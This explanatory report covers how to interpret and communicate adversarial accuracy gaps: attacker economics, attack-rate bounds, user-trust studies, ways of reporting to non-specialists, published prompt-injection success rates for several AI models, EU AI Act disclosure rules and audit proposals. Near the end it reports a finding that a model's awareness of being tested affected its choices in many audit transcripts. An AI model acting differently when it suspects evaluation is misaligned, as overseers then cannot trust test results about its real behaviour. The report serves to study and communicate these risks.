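Suppose an attempt costs $3, a success earns $10 and there is no penalty for failure. Attacks are then profitable only if more than 30% succeed. All of them succeed against the undefended model, but only 24.72% succeed against the defended one, so only attacks on the undefended model are profitable. If the defence makes attackers give up and send ordinary inputs, the defended model's failure rate is 6.4%, however many attackers there were before. It then makes fewer errors than the undefended model if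 attackers would have altered more than about 5.9% of inputs without the defence. This threshold is slightly lower than the 7.3% that applies without deterrence.

If an attempt costs only $1, attacking either model is profitable, so the defence deters nobody. Samsinger and colleagues think this is the usual situation, since attempts are cheap and attackers seldom face punishment. A rational attacker would then alter every input they could. The most important number is therefore the largest share of inputs that attackers could control. Samsinger and colleagues suggest it might be as low as 1% in practice, but they give no measurements to support this, and the share must vary a great deal between, say, a museum catalogue and a spam filter.

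Their model also assumes that attackers know their chances of success. Real attackers might waste effort on a strong defence or overlook a weak one. Still, the economics are a good reason not to copy a value of *q* from one system to another. A company that counts few attacks on its current model may see many more after deploying one that is easier to fool.

### Clustered attacks and unequal harm

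A yearly average can hide days when the failure rate is much higher. If attackers alter 0.1% of inputs over a year, the opening example's classifier has an average failure rate of 5.045%. If traffic is steady, that average is the same whether the attacks are spread evenly or all come on one day in every hundred, when attackers alter 10% of inputs. In the second case, the failure rate on those days is 9.5%, and an owner who planned for enough staff to correct 5% of the classifier's answers would have nearly twice as much work as expected.

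Errors can also differ in how much harm they do. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. At *q* = 0.1%, the same classifier makes about 4,995 errors on ordinary inputs and 50 on altered ones in every 100,000 inputs. If an error on an altered input is 1,000 times as harmful as one on an ordinary input, those 50 errors make up about 1% of the failures but cause about 91% of the total harm.

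The average severity is hard to estimate when rare disasters dominate it. A few hundred recorded failures may include no disasters, and the estimated average would then be far too low. Estimating the rate of each serious kind of failure separately would be more useful, even if the result is only an upper limit.

### Bounds for an unknown attack rate

The evidence on how often real attackers alter inputs is too limited to justify a single value of *q*. Biggio and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how many attacks, or what kinds, a classifier will face, and they recommend testing a series of plausible scenarios. In the mixture formula, this means using a range of values for *q*.

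The failure rate rises steadily with *q*, so the ends of the range give the bounds. If attackers alter between 0 and 1% of inputs, the opening example's classifier fails on between 5% and 5.45% of them. This upper bound relies on the measured gap, which a stronger attack could widen. To be safe, we can assume that every attack succeeds. The gap then equals clean accuracy, and the upper bound is

clean error rate + *q* × clean accuracy,

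or 5.95% for *q* = 1%. The classifier can't do worse than this unless the clean error rate or the limit on *q* is wrong. When attacks are rare, a good limit on their number is therefore worth more than a precise gap. If attackers might alter every input, the same bound is 100%, which is no use to anyone.

A range can also be enough to choose between two models. If attackers alter between 1% and 5% of inputs, the undefended CIFAR-10 model makes fewer errors throughout the range, because the break-even point is 7.3%. If an error on an altered input is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to 0.8%, and the defended model is better throughout the same range. If the range is instead 5% to 10% and all errors are equally harmful, the choice depends on the true value, and the owner needs better evidence about attacks.

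One way to limit *q* is to have people examine a random sample of inputs for signs of tampering. Finding nothing doesn't prove that *q* is zero. If the true share is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers find no altered inputs among 1,000, *q* could still be as high as about 0.3%. With that limit, the classifier's failure rate is between 5% and about 5.3%, even if every attack succeeds. If the reviewers would notice only half of the altered inputs, the limit on *q* doubles to about 0.6%.

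A system that gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure could still fail about three times in every 1,000 uses. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million independent trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble actual use. If a company's own testers fail in a thousand attacks, the company still can't infer a limit on how often an outsider with a better method would succeed.

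It is easy to overestimate how independent trials are. If the 1,000 trials are really 100 photographs in ten almost identical versions each, they provide little more evidence than 100 trials, and the limit is closer to 3% than 0.3%. Failures in use can also cluster. Pan and colleagues checked for this in self-driving cars, using monthly counts of how often the cars dropped out of autonomous mode. The variance of the counts was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, but close to the expected level for the other two companies. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the clustering, they could no longer distinguish that fall from no change.

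## What do non-experts conclude from accuracy figures and warnings?

Suppose someone with no technical training reads that the classifier in the opening example gets 95% of ordinary photographs right and 50% of attacked ones. They might expect only half of its answers to be right in daily use. They might average the two figures and expect about 73% to be right, or ignore the second figure because they can't imagine anyone attacking them. If attackers alter one photograph in a thousand, about 95% of the classifier's answers will be right.

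These misreadings are guesses. A brief search found no experiment that showed lay people a model's clean and adversarial accuracy and measured what they concluded about its reliability, though one may exist. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studies people's trust under attack, but the attack is a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and the experiment measures how much people trust that answer. Other experiments have tested how people react to a warning about small changes, to a single accuracy figure, or to mistakes they see. Applying any of these results to the accuracy gap is extrapolation.

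### A warning about small changes did not lower trust

The closest match is *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 418 UK adults recruited through an online panel judged the results of an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of skin. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

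Each participant judged 15 cases, each showing the photograph, a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The first two ratings were so closely correlated (0.93) that the researchers combined them into one measure of trust.

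Before the cases, each participant received one of five briefings at random.

| Briefing | What it included | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71.2 |
| Limitation | The same as full disclosure, plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the result | 73.1 |

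The group that received the warning trusted the system most. Its average trust score was 6.3 points above that of the low-information group, or 5.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences such as participants' general tendency to trust such systems. That is a little under half of the typical spread between participants. In the abstract, the researchers report only that disclosing limitations affected *trust calibration*, the match between people's trust and the system's actual performance, so a reader could easily assume that the warning made people more cautious.

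The low-information group saw no examples, so that difference can't be attributed to the warning alone. A better comparison is the full-disclosure group, which received everything except the warning. The warned group's trust was 1.9 points higher than this group's, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.42). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points lower to 7 points higher. The warning therefore probably didn't reduce trust by much, but it's unclear from this study whether it raised trust.

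Participants seem to have noticed the warning. On questions that checked whether they had taken in the briefing, the warned group averaged 3.99 out of 5 and the others 3.40. But everyone then read that AI and people may reach their predictions in very different ways, and that this doesn't affect whether the predictions are valid. That reassurance may have weakened the warning.

Higher trust isn't necessarily a mistake either. In all five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the share of correct predictions in the cases people saw, though Ventura and colleagues suspect this match was a coincidence. They also measured how far each person's trust was from six benchmarks of the system's performance. After adjusting for background differences, they found that the warned and low-information groups differed significantly on three of the six.

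The researchers had expected calibration to improve with experience, but they found no evidence that it did. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or 3 points over the session, and this small trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the briefings. These findings are weak evidence about experience in general because the researchers couldn't get reliable results from their models of calibration over time. Participants also never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to discover which predictions were wrong.

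The set of 15 cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the benchmarks, while the briefing explained about 3%. Part of that 31% may come from differences in the benchmarks, because most of them varied between sets, so two people with identical trust ratings could be at different distances from their benchmarks.

This study provides limited evidence about attacks because it tested rotation, blur and brightness, which are changes a careless photographer might make, and nobody searched for the most damaging version. The warning also included no accuracy figures. People might react more strongly if they learned that someone could deliberately fool the system, or if they saw an accuracy figure as low as 50%. They might also behave differently if they were deciding whether to see a doctor instead of moving a slider.

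### Even a low accuracy figure can raise reliance

An experiment from 2018 suggests that a low accuracy figure might not discourage people from relying on a model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers in the United States to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every right answer.

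Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. People's accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw the model's prediction for each review, and to 74.6% when they also read that the model was about 87% accurate.

Lai and Tan then told other groups that the model was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although its predictions had not changed. They measured trust by how often people gave the same answer as the model. Trust fell only slightly as the claimed accuracy fell, and people who read "50%" still followed the model significantly more often than people who read no figure.

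Half of the reviews were fake, so a model with 50% accuracy would be no better than a coin toss, and a reader who understood the figure would have ignored the model's advice. Following the advice happened to help because the model was actually 87% accurate, not 50% as claimed. If the model had been as bad as claimed, the extra trust would not have helped.

Another group read that the model was about 50% accurate, "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". The added clause lowered trust by about 10% and people's own accuracy by about 7%, so that neither differed significantly from the results with no figure. Stating the accuracy as a frequency may have helped people understand it, or it may have worked just by drawing attention to the low accuracy a second time. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

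People may treat any extra detail as a reason to trust a model. Another version of the task highlighted words in each review and left out the accuracy figure. People followed the model 78.7% of the time when the highlighted words were those that had most influenced it, and 73.4% when the words were random. Even random highlighting raised trust significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. This could also explain why trust in the skin-cancer study was lowest among people who received the least information, although that study didn't test this explanation.

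Stating a model's accuracy doesn't always measurably increase people's trust in it. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later study that used tutorials to teach people how to spot fake reviews, found no significant increase in trust from adding guidelines and an accuracy statement. People did trust the model more when it was right than when it was wrong. The tutorials may have given them a better basis for judging it than a percentage, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

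Some designers of AI products are wary of showing lay users percentages, partly because people rarely put a number on how sure they are. The 50% result is another reason for caution. If it carried over to the accuracy gap, telling people that a model is 50% accurate under attack might make them rely on it more than telling them nothing about attacks. That is a long extrapolation, because Lai and Tan's participants saw only one figure, and 50% might look alarming next to a clean accuracy of 95%.

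### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

People who use a model for long enough also form their own impression of how often it is right. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments on how this impression interacts with the model's stated accuracy. They measured how much participants said they trusted the model and how often participants changed their own predictions to match its predictions. Stated and observed accuracy both affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on the accuracy people observed.

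*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a study of how people perceive different kinds of mistakes, describes experiments in which participants reported more trust in models with high stated accuracy, but the effect shrank when they saw the model do worse. It also cites research in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than human forecasters overall. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) considered the model's confidence in each prediction as well as its stated and observed accuracy. Ventura and colleagues conclude from such studies that observed accuracy often outweighs both stated accuracy and confidence, although early impressions can last.

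Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested how a classifier's accuracy affects trust when people see its answers but aren't given an accuracy figure. They recruited 327 people and kept the results of 286. Participants first decided by themselves whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then judged the same tweets again while seeing the classifier's answers. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it gave faithful explanations, meaningless ones or none.

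Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Without explanations, the average score on a trust questionnaire was 3.0 for the 97% classifier, 2.6 for the 76% classifier and 2.0 for the 3% classifier, and scores typically varied by about 0.5 between people. Participants rated the 3% classifier much less predictable than the 97% one, even though it always gave the opposite answer and was therefore just as predictable. Anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 97% of the time.

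People's reported trust didn't always match their behavior. Faithful explanations lowered reported trust in the 97% classifier from 3.0 to 2.7. But people who saw these explanations switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanation. These percentages are rough, because a classifier that is 97% accurate makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets, and each group had only about 32 people. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about studies that measure trust only with a questionnaire or slider, including the skin-cancer study.

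Smaller changes in accuracy may go unnoticed. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people worked with a system that detected objects in images while its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The study found no significant effect of these changes on trust. But people who had to correct the system's mistakes trusted it less, even when it was improving, although having to make corrections explained only about 5% of the variation in trust.

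Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise were more likely to agree that the system was updating correctly than those who saw no change. Those who saw accuracy fall didn't differ significantly from either group. If people often miss a decline in front of them, they are unlikely to notice a weakness that shows up only under attack.

Experience with a model also teaches people mostly about its clean accuracy. If attackers alter one input in a thousand, someone who looks at 15 results has only about a 1.5% chance of seeing an altered input, and after 100 results the chance is still under 10%. If experience outweighs stated figures, a published accuracy under attack may soon stop influencing people, and the user of a fraud filter could become too confident just before an attack begins. None of these experiments tested whether published figures lose their influence this way.

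### Learners who saw accuracy before and after an attack

Participants in one study saw both accuracies, but they weren't lay people. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) describes AdvEx, an interactive tool for teaching students about attacks on image classifiers. For each of two models, AdvEx draws one bar for accuracy on unaltered images and another for accuracy under attack. Users move a slider to change the perturbation budget, which raises or lowers the second bar. The tool also shows individual images before and after the attack, along with the model's confidence in each category.

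You et al. tested AdvEx with 12 people aged 21 to 31 from a local university. All had completed at least one machine-learning project but knew little about attacks. They took a quiz, used the tool for about 16 minutes on average, and then took a longer quiz that repeated the original questions and added ten new ones. The researchers left two people out of the main analysis because they got fewer than half of the basic machine-learning questions right. For the other ten, the average score on the material AdvEx teaches rose from 50% to 93%.

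This large improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group, so a short article might have taught the same people just as much. The participants had also seen some of the questions before.

The published averages imply that the two participants excluded for lacking basic knowledge of machine learning improved from 60% to about 73% with AdvEx, a gain of 13 points compared with 43 for the others. Two people are too few to prove anything, but if their results are typical, the display is harder to learn from without some background. The averages therefore give little support to the researchers' suggestion that AdvEx also works for people without this knowledge, which they base on the results still being significant with those two included.

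Seven specialists also tried the tool. They liked it, but sometimes struggled to tell which images the model had got wrong before the attack and which it got wrong because of the attack. Readers have to make the same distinction to understand an accuracy gap. If specialists can lose track of it in a tool designed to teach the subject, lay readers may well do so when they see only two percentages, though nobody has tested this.

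The ten learners used only one attack, the quick single-step method from 2014, so someone who read the second bar as the worst case would be too optimistic. The quiz tested what people had learned about attacks and had no question about whether a model was reliable enough for a particular job, so the study can't show whether seeing the gap helps people decide that.

### Households whose heating was attacked

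People might judge the risk better if they had lived with an AI system under attack. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed 18 people in 10 English homes for seven weeks. Each home received a smart radiator valve and an app that learned what temperature the household preferred at different energy prices. The app's charts and log explained what it had learned and why it had changed the temperature.

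After about three weeks, the researchers trained the participants to recognise attacks. They then simulated six on each home, two of each kind:

| Attack | What the researchers did | Traces in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoning | Entered 40 false temperature settings, which the system learned from | False settings visible in the log |
| Hidden poisoning | Entered the same false settings | Settings hidden, but their effects still visible |
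| Evasion | Tripled the energy prices that the system used for five hours | False prices visible |

Only the third kind resembles the attacks behind an accuracy gap, because it changed the model's input, not the model. Participants said it was by far the hardest to detect. One woman noticed something odd in the log but decided it wasn't an attack. The study may have added to the difficulty, because the prices in the app weren't the ones people paid, and one participant admitted forgetting about them.

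Some people missed attacks because they relied on a single sign. One man looked only for settings in the log that nobody in his home had entered, which works for simple poisoning but not for the other two kinds. Others saw attacks too readily. The app had a dial that showed how strongly a household responded to prices, and one woman concluded that there had been an attack because the dial pointed to a red section. Two other participants realised that their own choices could also move the dial into the red.

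Understanding the model sometimes helped. One participant became suspicious when the system chose 15°C, then checked a chart and saw that this was its normal response to a high price. But McAreavey and colleagues found that most people seldom opened the most detailed charts, even when looking for attacks, and mainly used the log and a simpler page about what the system had learned.

The researchers interviewed a small group, recruited mostly through personal contacts, and all but one had been to college or university. The results therefore can't show what share of attacks lay people would detect. Participants also had far more reason to suspect an attack than most users have, because there were six attacks in four weeks and households could earn a £10 voucher for each one they diagnosed correctly. Nobody saw an accuracy figure, so the study shows how people look for attacks rather than how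 they interpret a gap between clean and adversarial accuracy.

Some people also changed how they used the system because they expected attacks. The main remedy for poisoning was to reset what the app had learned, and the average number of single-profile resets rose from 0.7 in the first phase to 6.1 in the second. One man stopped teaching the system his preferences because he expected another attack to force him to start again.

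## How should a gap be reported to people who are not specialists?

The classifier in the opening example got 95 of 100 unaltered photographs right, and 50 of the same 100 right after an attack. A writer can describe this result accurately, or nearly so, and still mislead readers.

### Presentations that mislead

"It fails half the time" omits that the failure rate applies to photographs altered by an attacker. Readers would expect 50 wrong answers in every 100, when they should expect 5 if nobody alters their photographs. A museum might therefore turn down a classifier that would have suited it well.

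Saying "It is only 50% reliable" makes the same mistake, and it treats accuracy under attack as a measure of reliability. It also makes the classifier sound no better than a coin toss, but if the classifier chooses among ten equally common categories, guessing would be right only 10% of the time.

If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 50%, a report can correctly say that accuracy falls by 47%, because the 45-point drop is 47% of 95. But a model that falls from 38% to 20% also loses 47% of its accuracy, so readers who see only the percentage can't tell a good model from a poor one. Some may subtract 47 from 100 and conclude that the classifier is still right 53% of the time. A writer who wants to sound more alarming can say, just as correctly, that the attack multiplies the error rate by ten, from 5% to 50%.

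A single altered photograph, such as one of a cat that the classifier now calls a dog, is easy to remember. Readers may conclude that an attacker can cause such an error on any photograph, or that these errors often happen by accident. In the example, the attack failed on 50 of the 100 photographs, and random changes cause far fewer errors than a deliberate search. A fairer report would show twenty photographs picked at random. On average, the classifier would still get ten right, nine would be wrong because of the attack, and one would have been wrong without it.

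Adversarial accuracy depends on the attacker, but a chart with two bars labelled "clean" and "adversarial" makes both accuracies look like fixed properties of the model. Readers may also think the bars represent good days and bad days that are equally common. If the accuracies are 95% and 50% and the vertical axis starts at 40% instead of zero, the clean bar is 5.5 times as tall as the adversarial bar, although clean accuracy is only 1.9 times as high.

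A small gap or a low attack success rate does not prove that a model is safe, though readers may take it that way. In 2026 The Decoder ran a headline saying that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers, meaning attacks through instructions planted in web pages. The evidence was that no attack had succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, that result would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The same article reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan. These are good results, but a reader of the headline might let the model handle payments without any other protection.

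### The same result in plain sentences

To describe the result properly, we have to know who is reading and what the attack was. Suppose that an online marketplace wants to use the classifier to find banned goods in sellers' photographs. Suppose also that the testers had a full copy of the model, could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, and ran one search of twenty steps per photograph. The marketplace's managers could then receive this notice:

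> The classifier sorted 95 out of 100 ordinary photographs correctly. Testers then altered the same photographs to make it fail, acting as an attacker who has a full copy of the classifier and can make each dot in a photograph up to 3% lighter or darker, which most people would not notice. They ran one computer search per photograph for a harmful change. The classifier sorted 50 of the altered photographs wrongly, including the 5 it had got wrong before. If nobody alters your photographs and they resemble the ones in the test, you can expect about 5 mistakes in every 100, not 50. The test was small, so the true number sorted correctly is probably between 89 and 98 out of 100 for ordinary photographs and between 40 and 60 for photographs altered in this way. A better attack could lower the second figure further. The testers did not try larger changes, such as stickers or cropping, repeated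 attacks on one photograph, or photographs taken in poor light. Some sellers would profit from getting banned goods past the classifier, so it should not approve photographs by itself. A person should check photographs from new sellers and a random sample of the rest.

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for 100 photographs. With 10,000 photographs, they would shrink to less than half a percentage point either way for clean accuracy and about one percentage point for accuracy under attack. Using more photographs would not reduce the possible error from a weak attack, so that error appears separately in the notice.

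A museum that catalogues its own collection could receive the same notice, but with advice that it can ignore the attack result and spend its money on checking difficult photographs, such as those taken in poor light.

### Which of these choices have evidence behind them?

Some experimental evidence supports using counts, because misplaced trust fell when Lai and Tan added a count to a stated accuracy of 50%. The evidence for pointing out the 5 earlier mistakes is weaker. Even specialists using You and colleagues' teaching tool sometimes confused such mistakes with ones caused by the attack, but nobody has tested whether a sentence like the one in the notice prevents that confusion.

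The advice at the end has only indirect support. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-cancer study, a warning without accuracy figures didn't measurably lower trust. That is a reason to try more specific advice, but it doesn't show that such advice works.

Everything else in the notice is based on judgement, including the description of the attacker, the ranges, the list of untested conditions and the order of the paragraphs. Talluri reviewed nine main sources on attack testing and found no user studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports. A long notice could even do harm if extra detail by itself makes people trust a product more.

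Researchers could test the notice fairly cheaply by showing it to one group and the two bare percentages to another. They could then ask both groups how many of the next 100 ordinary photographs the classifier will get right, and whether it should screen sellers' photographs on its own. The best answers are about 95 to the first question and no to the second.

### What developers publish

Developers of large AI models publish attack results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. In the summary of its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". This phrase could mean one extra response in ten requests or one in a thousand. Anthropic adds that safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests on claude.ai, Anthropic's website,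 so a company that uses the model without those instructions can't assume the same results.

OpenAI uses similar language in its September 2026 overview of GPT-6 Astra, which it calls "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall in the attack success rate from 40% to 20% would fit that description, and so would a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%. A customer would probably still need strong protection in the first case, and might need much less in the second.

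Some of Anthropic's reports from earlier in 2026 contain detailed figures, which VentureBeat and The Decoder have described. They concern planted instructions:

| Model | Test conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
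| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, but with safeguards, by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing, no safeguards, per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, but with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |

This is much more useful than an adjective, because a specialist can look for the conditions closest to the intended use. The 31.5% is more relevant to a company that builds its own browsing agent on Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's safeguards, and the 0.5% to a user of the protected version. But a journalist could describe the same model with either figure. VentureBeat put the higher one in its headline, and also reported that the protected rate fell to zero in all 129 environments when the model's step-by-step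 reasoning was off.

A non-specialist can tell from these figures that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's test, but nobody can tell how often either model will fail in use without knowing how often attackers try. The figures also don't measure an accuracy gap, because they leave out whether the agent finished the user's task.

Comparing developers is harder still. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported its GPT-5.5 results as a robustness score, where higher is better, and tested only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Someone who compared that score with Anthropic's attack success rates could easily rank the models in the wrong order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed their instructions directly into the chat, but failed more often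 when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. A figure for direct attacks would therefore give false reassurance to, for example, a company whose agent reads customers' e-mails.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), an outside reader of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, notes that Anthropic found signs of this awareness affecting the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit. cheema complains that the report gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit covered general behaviour rather than attacks, but the same problem could affect attack results. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, attacks will succeed less often in the test than in real use.

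### What EU law will require

So far, developers have largely chosen what to publish. The EU's AI Act will require disclosure for *high-risk* systems, a legal category covering many systems used in hiring and lending, as well as safety components of some products. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act turns some broad ethical principles into binding requirements for these systems.

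The main duty to disclose is in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text from July 2026. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must give instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use them. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. Among other things, they must state:

- the intended purpose of the system
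- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, including the accuracy metrics
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels
- any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- the measures for human oversight

Where appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for specific groups of people and the kind of input data it needs.

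The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and requires providers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. It discusses errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another, and it places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A deployer looking for what machine-learning researchers call robust accuracy may therefore have to look under "cybersecurity", while "robustness" may refer to faults and inconsistencies.

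Neither article mentions an accuracy gap, a perturbation budget or a number of tries. A provider could hardly omit the example's attack result, because Article 13 seems to cover an attack known to reduce accuracy from 95% to 50%. But the provider could probably choose how to express it, and a marketplace would learn almost nothing from "accuracy may decrease under adversarial conditions". Regulators and courts would have to decide whether such a sentence counts as complete and clear.

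These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products with their own EU safety laws. Both dates are later than first set. The information also goes to deployers rather than the public, so a job applicant whom a system rejects has no right under Article 13 to see its accuracy figures.

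Technical standards could supply much of the missing detail by specifying which tests to run and how to report them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that changed the dates, acknowledges that standards are late and that the delay has made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Without a common method, two providers can test similar systems against different attackers and declare figures that aren't comparable.

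### What an audit should report

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, published in October 2026, proposes audit requirements that are more specific than the Act. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 requirements from 74 studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added one more after reading their comments. These research proposals have no legal force.

Auditors reporting a gap should state the exact claim they are testing, the conditions they cover and the reasons for any exclusions. They should also state in advance what result would be acceptable. Their report should identify the system, data and test conditions to which the conclusion applies, along with limitations and unresolved problems. If a lack of time or money reduces the amount of testing, the conclusion should be narrower. The report should give non-technical readers a clear summary and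 let qualified readers examine the technical evidence.

By these requirements, the marketplace notice is incomplete. It doesn't identify the version of the classifier, so managers can't tell whether the result still applies after an update. It also has no pass mark. If the marketplace had decided beforehand to require at least 80 correct answers out of 100 under this attack, the notice could report that the classifier failed. Without a pass mark, managers have to decide whether 50 is good enough, and they may be tempted to decide after seeing the price.

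About 81% of the practitioners' ratings of the proposals were "agree" or "strongly agree", and the requirement for a documented report, at 87%, was among the most popular. But general statements like these are easy to agree with. Only about 8% of the people invited responded, and about 40% of the final sample had less than a year's experience in assessing or auditing robustness. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, and the ratings can't show whether non-specialists would understand the resulting reports.

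Some practitioners wanted common measures so that people could compare audits, while others warned against using identical methods everywhere or overburdening low-risk systems. Both concerns are reasonable. The museum and the marketplace, for example, could use the same definition of clean accuracy, but a full attack test would waste the museum's money.

### One score or a short profile?

The case for a single score is practical. VentureBeat reports that the system card covering Opus 4.6 has 212 pages, and few buyers will read that much for each product they consider. Scores are easy to compare, and an official score would require every provider to use the same test.

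A combined score can mislead because it depends on an assumption about how often attacks happen. Suppose the score is the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The classifier in the opening example would get (95 + 50) / 2, or 72.5. So would a second classifier with 75% clean accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack. On ordinary photographs, the first makes 5 errors in 100 and the second 25. If attackers alter every photograph, the first makes 50 and the second 30. The two are equally accurate only if attackers alter half of the photographs, which is what taking the average assumes. Different weights would imply a different assumption about how common attacks are, or how much harm they do.

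An average can also hide a serious weakness. When Talluri tested leading defended image models against several kinds of change, average accuracy was 23.5 points higher than accuracy in the worst case.

A pass-or-fail label is even shorter, but it makes small differences look large. If the pass mark were 50%, the classifier in the example would just pass, but another sample of 100 photographs could easily produce a fail. A label can also show only that testing was done. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the legal requirement into a checklist of yes/no items, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes whether accuracy under attack was 90% or 5%. The answer is useful for checking that the tests took place, but a buyer could mistake it for a good result.

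A short profile avoids these problems by reporting each figure separately. It could have four lines: accuracy on ordinary inputs, accuracy under a named attack, the worst result in any tested setting, and the most important things nobody tested. The profile takes more effort to read, and readers who don't know how likely attacks are may still give accuracy under attack too much or too little weight. Providers can also choose attacks that make their model look good, unless a standard or an auditor prevents them.

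A single score makes sense for products, perhaps spam filters, that all buyers use in much the same way and against similar attackers. Experts could then agree once on how to weight the results and publish the weights with the score. A profile is better for a general-purpose classifier or agent, whose users range from museums to banks. A label can still go at the top of the profile if it names the use, for example "suitable for cataloguing; needs human checks when screening sellers' photographs".
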